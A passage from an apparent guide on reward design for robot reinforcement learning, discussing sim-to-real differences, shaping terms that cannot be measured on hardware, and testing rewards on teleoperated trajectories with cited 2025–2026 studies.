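Moving to a real robot changes the dynamics, timing and sensors at once. Moving between simulators can matter too. Morgenstein (2026) warns in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that friction, delay and other settings measured for one simulator may not carry over exactly to another, because simulators solve the physics differently.

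Designers often change the reward as well when they move from simulation to real hardware. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) uses one reward for its simulation results and a smoother one for policies that will fly real aircraft. The smoother reward reduces the incentive to correct tiny tracking errors aggressively, which the researchers found important for reliable flight. Tests of the simulation reward don't cover this second reward.

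Some shaping terms can't be checked on the real robot. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), a flying robot learns to land on its wheels, and the shaping terms penalize hard impacts using contact forces that the simulator measures accurately. A robot without force sensors couldn't log these terms, so its designer would need a substitute, such as a limit on landing speed. In the same project, the policy transferred to the real robot only if training included the motors' response and a 20-millisecond delay in the agent's observations. The simulator needs to include both before the designer repeats any test there.

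A designer can test a reward on real trajectories before letting an agent control the robot. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested program-generated rewards this way. People operated a mobile robot by remote control on three tasks, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. On average, the rewards scored the successful attempt above the failed one in about 96.5 percent of pairs.

This repeats the trajectory comparison on real data, without the risk of a bad policy damaging the robot. But the researchers compared the average reward per time step, which hides any advantage from taking longer. A success that earns 0.6 per step for 100 steps has a higher average than a failure that earns 0.4 per step for 200, but a lower undiscounted total (60 against 80), so the designer should compare returns as well. People trying to do a task also rarely produce the odd behaviour an agent might find,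 so the designer should still test the saved exploits, by remote control if that is safe.

Once the agent runs on the robot, the designer can compare the rewards it earns with those the simulator predicts for the same states and actions. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes earlier work that trained the agent with a shaping term that steered it towards states where the two rewards differed. That term is an incentive to seek out the simulator's errors, so it needs the same tests as any other shaping term. The designer can avoid this problem by logging the differences without rewarding them.
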